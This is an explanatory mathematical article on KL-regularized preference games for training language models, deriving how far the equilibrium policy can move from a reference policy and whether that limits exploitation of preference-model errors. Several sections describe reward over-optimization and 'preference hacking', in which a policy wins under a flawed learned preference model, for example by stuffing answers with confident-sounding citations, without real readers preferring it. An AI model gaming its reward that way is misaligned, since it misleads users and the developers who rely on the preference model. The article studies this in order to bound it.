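# KL-regularized preference games and how far a reference policy limits exploitation of preference-model errors

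## What is a KL-regularized preference game, and why tie it to a reference policy?

A KL-regularized preference game is a method for training a language model on human comparisons of pairs of responses. Two players each choose a way of answering prompts. A learned model of human preference scores one player's answers against the other's, and each player is penalized for departing from a fixed starting model. The goal of training is to reach an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by answering differently. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, in which a language model learns to maximize a numerical score.

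RLHF used the KL penalty before preference games did, for much the same reason. The learned model of human preference contains errors, and optimizing a policy against that model tends to exploit them.

### Policies, comparisons and scalar rewards

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a probability distribution over responses given a prompt. This definition treats a language model as choosing whole responses and ignores how it generates them word by word. The *reference policy* $\mu$ is a fixed policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before any training on preferences.

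Preference data consist of comparisons in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. The *true preference relation* $P^*(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for a given prompt. One of the two must win, so $P^*(y \succ y') + P^*(y' \succ y) = 1$, a property called antisymmetry. Developers can't observe $P^*$ directly, so they fit a *preference model* $\hat P$ to a finite set of comparisons. The model estimates this probability for any pair of responses, including pairs unlike anything in the data. Below, $P$ denotes any antisymmetric preference function, true or learned. The notation omits the prompt because every definition applies to each prompt separately, with an average over prompts at the end.

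Standard RLHF takes a shortcut, the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that each response carries a scalar reward $r(y)$ and that

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

A reward gap of 0 means an even contest, a gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Developers choose $r$ so as to make the recorded picks as likely as possible, and then look for the policy that solves

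$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \mu), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right].$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable a response is under the trained policy than under the reference. The KL divergence averages its logarithm over responses that the trained policy itself produces, in units called nats. A policy that always gives one particular response, to which $\mu$ assigned a probability of 1%, sits $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats away from $\mu$. The *KL coefficient* $\beta$ is the price of each nat. (Notation varies here. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write $\beta$ for the inverse of this price, so that a larger $\beta$ in their survey means a weaker penalty.)

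The divergence averages over $\pi$ rather than $\mu$, so the penalty is large where the trained policy puts substantial probability on outputs that $\mu$ almost never produces. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the most common regularizer in RLHF as of 2026, used to prevent over-optimization. Without a check like this, the learned reward can keep rising while the text degenerates into repeated phrases, sudden switches of language, or mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a very wrong answer.

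### What a single score cannot represent

The case for dropping the scalar reward starts from an old voting paradox, which Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply to language models. Take three responses A, B and C, and a population in three equal groups with these rankings:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
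| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each individual here has consistent preferences, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each preference has a two-thirds majority. A reward function that agreed with all three majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible with or without the logistic formula. Liu and colleagues prove that, barring exact ties, some reward function matches the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no such cycle.

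Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a reward that can be set freely for each response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the comparison pool. For this population, if the pool contains A, B and C equally often, all three averages are one half. The three fitted rewards are therefore equal, and the model predicts an even split on each pair, even though two-thirds of the population prefers one response to the other.

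A small change in the population shows why this can matter for training. Suppose that of 100 people, 34 belong to group 1 and 33 to each of the others. A now has a slightly higher average win rate than B or C, and so the highest fitted reward. With $\beta$ close to zero, the RLHF policy answers A every time, although 66 of the 100 people prefer C. If group 2 has the extra member instead, the policy answers B every time. Munos and colleagues construct a similar jump with a slightly different population. In the game they propose, the solution hardly changes. For the 34–33–33 population, it mixes A, B and C with probabilities 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. Each response then wins exactly half its comparisons against the mixture, so no other policy wins a majority against it. They regard this as better aligned with a divided public, which is partly a value judgment, since any single user still gets one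 answer drawn at random.

The theorems leave it unclear how often cycles arise in practice. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of all ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produce a cycle. With three or more labelers who draw their rankings at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But random rankings are a strong assumption, and a cycle need not affect which response the game selects. In a four-response example from the same paper, three responses form a cycle but the fourth beats each of them, so the game selects the fourth.

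*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in human preferences, but Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long disputed whether individual people have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a language model's repeated pairwise choices can also form cycles, and explains those choices as a blend of several internally consistent orderings. This is relevant because a preference model may start out as a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers.

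A simpler argument for pairwise preference models is that they can be more accurate. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same LLaMA3-8B checkpoint on the same data. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test set for such models, the pairwise model scored 94.8% and the reward model 87.8%. On chat and safety, they were within two points of each other. The paper also notes that Bradley–Terry models in practical RLHF reach an accuracy of only about 70%. That figure is weak evidence for cycles, because ordinary disagreement among labelers would lower the accuracy of any model. The RewardBench results are better evidence that comparing two responses directly helps, at least on some tasks, though $\hat P$ still has errors.

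Even where the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, maximizing reward and winning comparisons can favor different policies when the policy is restricted. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards 0, $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the policy must give the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio gives an expected reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. Yet the third response wins 50 of 99 comparisons against the mixture. This happens because expected reward keeps rising with the size of the second response's lead, while its win rate cannot exceed 1. A KL penalty also restricts the policy, though softly, so the choice between rewards and preferences matters whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

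### The game and its equilibrium

To turn preferences between responses into preferences between policies, draw one response from each policy and ask how often the first wins:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

One player chooses $\pi$ and receives this win rate, and the other chooses $\pi'$ and receives $P(\pi' \succ \pi)$. Antisymmetry makes the two payoffs add up to 1, so this is a *constant-sum game*, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies such that neither player can raise its own payoff by changing its policy alone. In the population of three equal groups, no single response is an equilibrium policy, because "always A" loses two thirds of its comparisons against "always C", and each of the other two responses loses to another by the same margin. The even mixture of all three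 wins exactly half of its comparisons against any policy. Social choice theorists have studied such mixtures for decades as *maximal lotteries*, as Halpern and colleagues recount.

The regularized game adds the penalty for both players:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\mu).$$

The number $\tau > 0$ is the *regularization strength*. Ye and colleagues write it as $1/\eta$, and several later papers write it as $\beta$. Its values are not directly comparable to those of the $\beta$ in RLHF, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 while rewards have no fixed scale. The same number can therefore mean a severe penalty in one setting and a trivial one in the other.

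The last term has a plus sign, so the first player's payoff rises as the opponent moves further from $\mu$. This makes $P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi')$ and $P_\tau(\pi' \succ \pi)$ add up to 1 again. The first player doesn't control $\pi'$, so its task is still to maximize its own win rate minus its own penalty. We can return to the example of three equal groups, with a reference policy that gives A, B and C equally often and $\tau = 0.1$. "Always A" is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ nats from the reference, so its penalty is 0.11. Against the reference itself, it wins half the time, and its payoff is $0.5 - 0.11 = 0.39$. Against "always B", which has the same penalty, the penalties cancel and the payoff is the win rate of 0.67.

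Because the game is symmetric, its value is $\tfrac12$. If both players use the same policy, the penalties cancel and each wins half the time; *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) derives $P(\pi \succ \pi) = \tfrac12$ for every policy from antisymmetry. Either player can therefore get a payoff of $\tfrac12$ by copying the other, so neither gets less than that in equilibrium. Since the payoffs add up to 1, neither can get more.

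Write $\pi_\tau$ for the equilibrium policy, the *regularized equilibrium*. Against every rival $\pi$ its payoff $P_\tau(\pi_\tau \succ \pi)$ is at least $\tfrac12$, which rearranges to

$$P(\pi_\tau \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \tau\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu)\big].$$

A rival policy that stays at least as close to the reference $\mu$ as $\pi_\tau$ does cannot win a majority of comparisons against $\pi_\tau$. A rival farther from $\mu$ might, and the inequality limits how large its majority can be. The penalty therefore keeps $\pi_\tau$ closer to $\mu$ but weakens the unregularized game's guarantee that no rival can win a majority against its solution.

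A simpler method fixes the opponent at the reference policy $\mu$. The *best response to the reference* is the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $P(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods with a predetermined opponent as ordinary optimization and argues that they offer no guarantee against stronger opponents.

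### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

Without the penalty, a preference game can have many equilibria. If people are indifferent between all responses, for example, every policy wins half its comparisons, so any pair of policies is an equilibrium. With a penalty of any size, the only equilibrium in this case has both players at $\mu$. Munos and colleagues prove more generally, in their Proposition 1, that the regularized game has a unique Nash equilibrium for every $\tau > 0$.

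The win rate is linear in each player's policy and the KL divergence is convex, so the first player maximizes a concave function and the second minimizes a convex one. A classical minimax theorem guarantees that such games have an equilibrium.

For uniqueness, suppose that two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ were each a best reply to itself. At a best reply no small shift of probability between responses can help, which means that the quantity

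$$P(y \succ \pi_i) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_i(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

takes the same value for every response $y$, for $i = 1$ and for $i = 2$. Subtract the second expression from the first, multiply by $\pi_1(y) - \pi_2(y)$ and add up over all responses. The sum must be zero, because the difference is constant and the weights add up to zero. The preference terms contribute

$$P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_1) - P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_1) + P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_2) = \tfrac12 - 1 + \tfrac12 = 0,$$

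and the penalty terms contribute $-\tau\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)]$. Hence both divergences are zero and the two policies are the same. The published proof runs the same cancellation for both players at once, which also rules out equilibria in which the players differ.

The uniqueness proof works for any preferences, whether cyclic, transitive or nonsensical, as long as the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1. Uniqueness therefore makes $\pi_\tau$ a well-defined target but does not guarantee that it is a good one. The proof also assumes that a policy's probabilities can be adjusted freely. When the policy is a neural network, the payoff is not generally concave in its weights, and whether training reaches $\pi_\tau$ is a separate question that depends on the algorithm.

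The regularized equilibrium is related to an older concept in economics, the *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995 for players who choose imperfectly. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) describes it as the equilibrium when payoffs are perturbed by noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. Players then favor better actions without always taking the best one. In the equations that *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff divided by a temperature. The same equations describe a game in which each player gets a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its own play.

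If $\mu$ is uniform over $n$ responses, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) = \log n - H(\pi)$, where $H$ is the entropy, so penalizing KL divergence from a uniform reference is equivalent to rewarding entropy. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) treats the quantal response equilibrium as this uniform case and notes that its results extend to other references. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "quantal response equilibrium" directly to the preference game, where the reference probabilities multiply the exponential.

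The equilibrium allows for perturbed payoffs, but not for a faulty preference model. The noise in McKelvey and Palfrey's account is a fresh random disturbance to each player's view of each action. An error in $\hat P$ is fixed, so it favors the same responses every time, and a training process that samples enough responses can find the favored ones and make them more likely.

### The motives for the penalty

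Munos and colleagues give two reasons for tying the players to the reference policy $\mu$. The preference model may be more accurate on responses that $\mu$ produces, for instance because $\mu$ generated the training data. Also, $\mu$ may be a known safe policy that the players must stay close to. Ye and colleagues also make the first argument, saying that the preference model is only "locally" accurate and often performs poorly on responses unlike its training data. They add that labelers can be unrepresentative or make mistakes. They also argue that a generative language model should be random, and that the penalty keeps it so, whereas pure optimization could make it deterministic. They interpret the regularization strength as the degree of trust in the source of the preferences, although in practice developers set it by trial and error.

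The accuracy motive is compatible with another claim by Munos and colleagues, that a preference model depends much less than a reward model on which policy generated the data, because that claim concerns an ideal case. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, $\hat P$ matches $P^*$ on every pair in the data, however often each pair occurs. The best-fitting rewards, by contrast, shift with the mix of responses when preferences violate Bradley–Terry. With finite data, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, the quality of $\hat P$ again depends on how many comparisons lie nearby. *Coverage* is the term for how well the data represent the responses that the trained policy and its rivals produce.

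The accuracy motive and the safety motive may call for different reference policies. Accuracy is a reason to stay near the data, and safety is a reason to stay near a policy that someone has reason to trust. If $\mu$ generated the comparisons, one penalty serves both purposes. But Ye and colleagues note that developers also collect comparisons on responses from other, more powerful models. A policy can then be close to $\mu$ in KL divergence even though the training data for $\hat P$ included few responses like the ones it produces. The penalty is even less suited to labeler mistakes, which can occur very close to $\mu$, where it is weakest.

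None of the guarantees so far covers errors in the preference model. Halpern and colleagues report that, for any reference policy and regularization strength, the regularized equilibrium has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average human welfare among all rules that learn only from anonymous pairwise comparisons. The guarantee is relative to policies that move no farther from $\mu$, and it takes the population's true preferences as given. Similarly, when Cai and colleagues call the equilibrium policy resistant to exploitation, they mean exploitation by rival policies under the preference function that defines the game.

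*Preference hacking* is a different kind of exploitation: a policy scores well under $\hat P$ by exploiting errors in $\hat P$, without people preferring what it writes. Suppose $\hat P$ gives answers stuffed with confident-sounding citations a 90% chance of beating any alternative, while readers would choose them 30% of the time. The game played with $\hat P$ rewards both players for such answers. Its equilibrium still satisfies every inequality above, with $\hat P$ in place of $P$, but readers may like the result less than the reference policy. Ye and colleagues adopted the penalty because the preference model is only locally accurate, yet they warn that fitting $\hat P$ and then solving this same regularized game "typically leads to severe reward over-optimization". Finite data cannot give accurate estimates for every pair, and optimization pushes the policy toward the unreliable ones.

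The penalty still applies to any departure from $\mu$, and the gain from any error in $\hat P$ is limited because a win rate cannot exceed 1. The central question about these games is whether these two facts guarantee that $\tau$ bounds the damage when $\hat P$ differs from $P^*$.

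## How far from the reference policy can the equilibrium move?

The distance between the regularized equilibrium $\pi_\tau$ and the reference policy $\mu$ has an upper bound that depends only on $\tau$. The derivation uses only the antisymmetry of $P$ and the fact that its values lie between 0 and 1, so the same bound holds for the true $P^*$ and the learned $\hat P$, regardless of how accurate $\hat P$ is.

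### The equilibrium as a reweighted reference

For the equilibrium, the best-reply condition from the uniqueness proof becomes

$$P(y \succ \pi_\tau) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\tau(y)}{\mu(y)} = c$$

with the same constant $c$ for every response $y$. Solving for $\pi_\tau(y)$ gives the fixed-point formula

$$\pi_\tau(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_\tau)/\tau}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The equilibrium takes the reference probability of each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's win rate. Horwitz and colleagues write the same equation in terms of logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities: the equilibrium logits are the reference logits plus the win rate divided by $\tau$.

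The formula has $\pi_\tau$ on both sides because the weights depend on win rates against the equilibrium itself, so it describes the equilibrium but doesn't give a way to compute it. In one simple case, we can compute the change from the reference policy directly. Suppose response A beats every other response with probability $q$, and the others tie among themselves. If the equilibrium gives A with probability $p$, then A's win rate against the equilibrium is $p/2 + (1-p)q$, and the win rate of any other response is $p(1-q) + (1-p)/2$. The difference is $q - \tfrac12$ for every $p$. So the equilibrium multiplies the reference policy's odds of A by $e^{(q - 1/2)/\tau}$, which is $e^{1/(2\tau)}$ if A always wins.

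The equilibrium gives a response positive probability exactly when $\mu$ does, because the exponential in the formula is always positive. This follows from using the KL divergence as the penalty. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that the explicit exponential solution is special to KL. They list other penalties that researchers have tried, including one based on Tsallis entropy, which can encourage policies that use only a few responses.

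### Bounds on the likelihood ratio

To find the constant $c$, average the best-reply condition over responses drawn from $\pi_\tau$. The win rate averages to $\tfrac12$, because the equilibrium is playing against itself, and the logarithm averages to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu)$. Hence $c = \tfrac12 - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu)$, and substituting this back gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\tau(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac{P(y \succ \pi_\tau) - \tfrac12}{\tau} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu).$$

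The left side is the logarithm of the response's likelihood ratio. The first term on the right is the response's probability of beating the equilibrium policy minus one half, divided by $\tau$. The second term is the same for all responses and is never negative, so a response that beats the equilibrium policy with probability one half is at least as likely under that policy as under $\mu$.

Now compare two responses. The common term cancels, so their log ratios differ by the difference of their win rates divided by $\tau$, which is at most $1/\tau$. The likelihood ratios also average to 1 over responses drawn from $\mu$, so they cannot all lie above 1 or all below it. Every ratio must then satisfy

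$$e^{-1/\tau} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_\tau(y)}{\mu(y)} \;\le\; e^{1/\tau}.$$

The identity gives a tighter lower bound. The first term is smallest when the win rate is zero, where it equals $-1/(2\tau)$, and the KL term can only raise the total, so no ratio falls below $e^{-1/(2\tau)}$. The same bounds apply to any set of responses, such as those that open with an apology, because the ratio for a set is an average of the ratios of its members.

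The upper end cannot be improved in the same way, but only rare responses can get near it. A response ties with itself, so its win rate against the equilibrium is at most $1 - \pi_\tau(y)/2$. If the equilibrium gives one response almost all the time, that response's win rate is close to $\tfrac12$ and its log ratio is close to the KL term alone, which is at most $1/(2\tau)$, as derived below. A ratio close to $e^{1/\tau}$ requires a response that beats the equilibrium nearly every time but is so improbable under $\mu$ that it remains rare after the increase.

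Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove the range from $e^{-1/\tau}$ to $e^{1/\tau}$ for every policy that reweights the reference by $e^{f(y)/\tau}$, where $f$ takes values between 0 and 1. They write $\eta$ for $1/\tau$ and remark that earlier studies had largely overlooked the property. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives a self-contained proof for the preference game in the lemma "The Nash policy and its reference coverage". This proof applies to any finite set of responses and allows preference probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Both papers state the lower end as $e^{-1/\tau}$, which is correct but looser than $e^{-1/(2\tau)}$.

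### Bounds on the average distance

Unlike the likelihood ratio, which describes one response at a time, the KL divergence summarizes the whole policy. The penalty uses one direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu)$. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\tau)$, averages the log of the inverse ratio over responses from the reference, so it is large when the trained policy assigns almost no probability to responses that the reference produces often.

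To bring in the second direction, average the identity over responses drawn from $\mu$ instead of $\pi_\tau$. The left side becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\tau)$ and the win rate becomes $P(\mu \succ \pi_\tau) = 1 - P(\pi_\tau \succ \mu)$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu) + \mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\tau) = \frac{P(\pi_\tau \succ \mu) - \tfrac12}{\tau} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\tau}.$$

The inequality holds because a win rate cannot exceed 1. Neither divergence can be negative, so each is at most $1/(2\tau)$. The equation also implies that the equilibrium beats the reference under the preference function that defines the game, unless the two policies are the same. At a given $\tau$, their total divergence is proportional to the amount by which the equilibrium's win rate against $\mu$ exceeds 1/2, so an equilibrium that wins 70% of comparisons has twice the total divergence of one that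 wins 60%.

*Total variation distance* is easier to interpret than KL. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no response in common. If the distance is 0.25, the frequency of any yes-or-no property of responses, such as containing a list, differs by at most 25 percentage points between the two policies.

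Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that a KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Write $D$ for the total variation distance between $\pi_\tau$ and $\mu$. Applying Pinsker to both directions gives

$$4D^2 \;\le\; \frac{P(\pi_\tau \succ \mu) - \tfrac12}{\tau}.$$

The right side is itself limited by $D$. To turn $\mu$ into $\pi_\tau$, one has to move an amount $D$ of probability from some responses to others. Each response's win rate against $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1, so the move can raise the policy's win rate by at most $D$ from its starting value of $\tfrac12$. Therefore $4D^2 \le D/\tau$, and

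$$D \le \frac{1}{4\tau}.$$

For $\tau$ below $\tfrac12$, a better bound is $D \le \sqrt{1/(8\tau)}$, which follows from the margin being at most $\tfrac12$. This bound reaches 1 at $\tau = 0.125$. Below that value, neither formula restricts $D$, since two policies can be at most 1 apart.

### The bounds in numbers

The table lists the limits for four regularization strengths. For comparison, the last two columns give the actual result in the simple game above when the reference policy gives response A 1% of the time and A always beats every other response.

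| $\tau$ | Likelihood ratio between | KL at most (nats) | Total variation at most | Probability of A at equilibrium | KL from reference reached (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 and 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.6% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 and 7.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 and 22,000 | 5 | no limit | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.008 | $7 \times 10^{-28}$ and $2 \times 10^{54}$ | 62.5 | no limit | almost 100% | 4.6 |

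At $\tau = 1$, the equilibrium policy must stay close to the reference. A response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time cannot rise above 2.7%, even if the preference model rates it as unbeatable. The same limit applies when the preferences are correct, so the policy also learns very little from them.

The last row uses 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues selected from four candidates between 0.005 and 0.02 for their text summarization experiments. Over that range, the KL ceiling falls from 100 nats to 25. At 0.008, the upper limit on the likelihood ratio is $e^{125}$, which is too high to restrict in practice anything the reference policy does even occasionally. A behavior with a reference probability of one in a billion could become nearly universal if the preference model favored it enough.

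Theoretical work that builds on the likelihood-ratio bound has the same difficulty with small $\tau$. Wu and colleagues study a learner that repeatedly fits a preference model, samples one response from the resulting equilibrium and one from $\mu$, and asks for a comparison. The learner needs no extra incentive to try unfamiliar responses, because an equilibrium that stays near a varied reference still produces varied responses. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) improves the guarantee for this learner but still allows a cumulative shortfall proportional to $e^{3/\tau}/\tau$. The exponential factor is about 20 at $\tau = 1$ and about $10^{163}$ at $\tau = 0.008$. In the paper's small simulation, with scalar rewards, three prompts and three responses, plain sampling did better under strong and moderate penalties, while a method with an explicit exploration bonus did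 better under a weak one.

### Ceilings, not predictions

The equilibrium can be much closer to the reference than the ceiling allows. In the population of three equal groups whose majority preferences form a cycle, suppose the reference gives A, B and C equally often. Each response then wins half its comparisons against the reference, so all the weights in the fixed-point formula are equal and $\pi_\tau = \mu$ for every $\tau$. The distance is therefore zero even at $\tau = 0.008$, where the ceiling is 62.5 nats.

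One direction of KL can also account for most of the total. In the table's last row, the equilibrium beats the reference in 99.5% of comparisons, so the two divergences must add up to $0.495/0.008 \approx 61.9$ nats, close to the ceiling. But $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu)$ is only 4.6 nats, the same as for a policy that always gives a response with a probability of 1% under the reference. The other 57 nats are in $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\tau)$, because the equilibrium gives almost no probability to the responses the reference usually gave. Developers usually monitor the divergence in the penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu)$, which can be modest even when behavior has changed completely.

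The KL divergence in the penalized direction can reach most of its ceiling only if the winning response is extremely rare under the reference policy $\mu$. For example, if $\mu$ gives A with probability $10^{-26}$ and A always wins, the equilibrium at $\tau = 0.008$ gives A 93% of the time, and its divergence from $\mu$ is 55.6 nats.

### Whole responses, not tokens

A probability of $10^{-26}$ is ordinary for a specific piece of text. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $\mu$ gives each token in a 50-token summary a probability of 30%, the probability of that exact summary is $0.3^{50} = e^{-60.2}$, or about $10^{-26}$. If the preference model rated this summary above all others, the equilibrium at $\tau = 0.008$ would produce it word for word about 91% of the time.

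The enormous likelihood ratios also look less strange when broken down by token. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so a policy that makes each of 50 tokens about 3.5 times as likely makes the whole response about $e^{62.5}$ times as likely. The bounds don't require the change to be spread evenly, and a policy may concentrate most of it in a few tokens, such as those that determine whether it answers or refuses.

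The ceiling also does not grow with length. A 500-token response with a probability of 30% per token has a reference probability of $e^{-602}$, and multiplying it by $e^{125}$ leaves it negligible. For long responses, even $\tau = 0.008$ prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single text, but the policy can still collapse onto a style. The set of all long responses with a certain tone or layout may have a reference probability of several percent, and the equilibrium can shift nearly all its probability to that set with a KL divergence of 3 or 4 nats. The texts within the set can remain as varied as before.

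### Exact equilibria and trained models

All these bounds describe the exact equilibrium, but training only approximates it, and the approximation can be poor when $\tau$ is small. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which repeatedly improves the policy against a blend of itself and the reference. They prove that after $T$ steps the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\pi_T)$ from the equilibrium to the current policy $\pi_T$ is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. With $\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 steps, the number they used in their experiments, the bound is still 12.5 nats. Lowering it to 1 nat would take about 125,000 steps.

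Even this theorem assumes a separate adjustable probability for every response and exact win rates. Under these assumptions, the likelihood ratios stay between $e^{-1/\tau}$ and $e^{1/\tau}$ throughout training if training starts from $\mu$. Each step of size $s$ multiplies the log ratios by $1 - s\tau$ and then adds $s$ times a win rate. If the log ratios were at most $1/\tau$ apart before the step, they are at most $(1 - s\tau)/\tau + s = 1/\tau$ apart after it. The version for language models drops both assumptions. It takes gradient steps on a network's weights, and it builds the blended opponent token by token, which yields a different distribution from the one in the theorem. A network cannot adjust each response independently, so an update that makes one response more likely can shift the probabilities of others by more than their win rates justify.

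An equation in Kang's proof shows how far a nearly optimal policy can be from the exact equilibrium. When any policy $\pi$ plays against $\pi_\tau$ in the regularized game, its payoff is

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi_\tau) = \tfrac12 - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\tau).$$

Suppose the trained policy gets a payoff of at least 0.49 against every opponent, just short of the game's value. With $\tau = 1$, the policy is then within 0.01 nats of the equilibrium. With $\tau = 0.008$, it can be 1.25 nats away, because under a weak penalty a larger departure barely reduces the payoff.

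The KL ceiling is more robust than the likelihood-ratio bound because it does not require an equilibrium. The reference policy $\mu$ scores exactly $\tfrac12$ against itself in the regularized game. If a trained policy $\pi$ scores at least as well against $\mu$, then $P(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) \ge \tfrac12$. Since the win rate is at most 1, the divergence is at most $1/(2\tau)$ on average over prompts, whatever the architecture or training algorithm. If the score falls short of $\tfrac12$ by $\varepsilon$, the ceiling rises by $\varepsilon/\tau$. Developers can estimate the win rate and the divergence by sampling from the trained model, but no feasible amount of sampling could check a limit on the likelihood ratio for every possible response.

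## Does the bound on movement limit exploitation of preference-model errors?

Keeping the equilibrium near $\mu$ limits how badly it can do with real readers. Under the true preferences $P^*$, a policy at total variation distance $D$ from $\mu$ wins at least $\tfrac12 - D$ of its comparisons with $\mu$. Since $D \le 1/(4\tau)$, the equilibrium wins at least $\tfrac12 - 1/(4\tau)$ of these comparisons, however bad $\hat P$ is. This lower bound is 25% at $\tau = 1$ and zero at $\tau = 0.5$. A guarantee for smaller $\tau$ needs some assumption about the errors, such as that they are small on every pair, or that large errors occur only on responses that $\mu$ rarely produces.

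### Small errors on every pair

Suppose that $\hat P(y \succ y')$ differs from $P^*(y \succ y')$ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair of responses. Let $\hat\pi$ be the regularized equilibrium under $\hat P$ and $\pi^*$ the one under $P^*$, with the same $\mu$ and $\tau$. The target of training is $\hat\pi$, although developers would like $\pi^*$.

Each policy satisfies the best-reply condition for its own preference function. Combining the two conditions as in the uniqueness proof, and using antisymmetry, gives

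$$\tau\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big] = \hat P(\hat\pi \succ \pi^*) - P^*(\hat\pi \succ \pi^*).$$

The right side is the amount by which $\hat P$ overrates $\hat\pi$ against $\pi^*$. To bound it, write $\Delta(y)$ for the error $\hat P(y \succ \pi^*) - P^*(y \succ \pi^*)$. This error averages to zero over responses drawn from $\pi^*$, because any policy wins half its comparisons against itself under both preference functions. The right side therefore equals

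$$\sum_y \big[\hat\pi(y) - \pi^*(y)\big]\,\Delta(y) \;\le\; 2D\varepsilon,$$

where $D$ now stands for the total variation distance between the two equilibria. By Pinsker's inequality the left side is at least $4\tau D^2$, so

$$D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2\tau}.$$

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves this stability result for two-player zero-sum games in general. Its lemma bounds the sum of the absolute changes in both players' probabilities by $2\varepsilon/\tau$, which reduces to the formula above when the players share one policy.

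The proof uses only the errors $\Delta(y)$, each averaged over the responses of $\pi^*$. If $\hat P$ overrates a response against some opponents and underrates it against others, the errors partly cancel. A consistent bias in favor of a response doesn't cancel, and training can exploit this kind of error.

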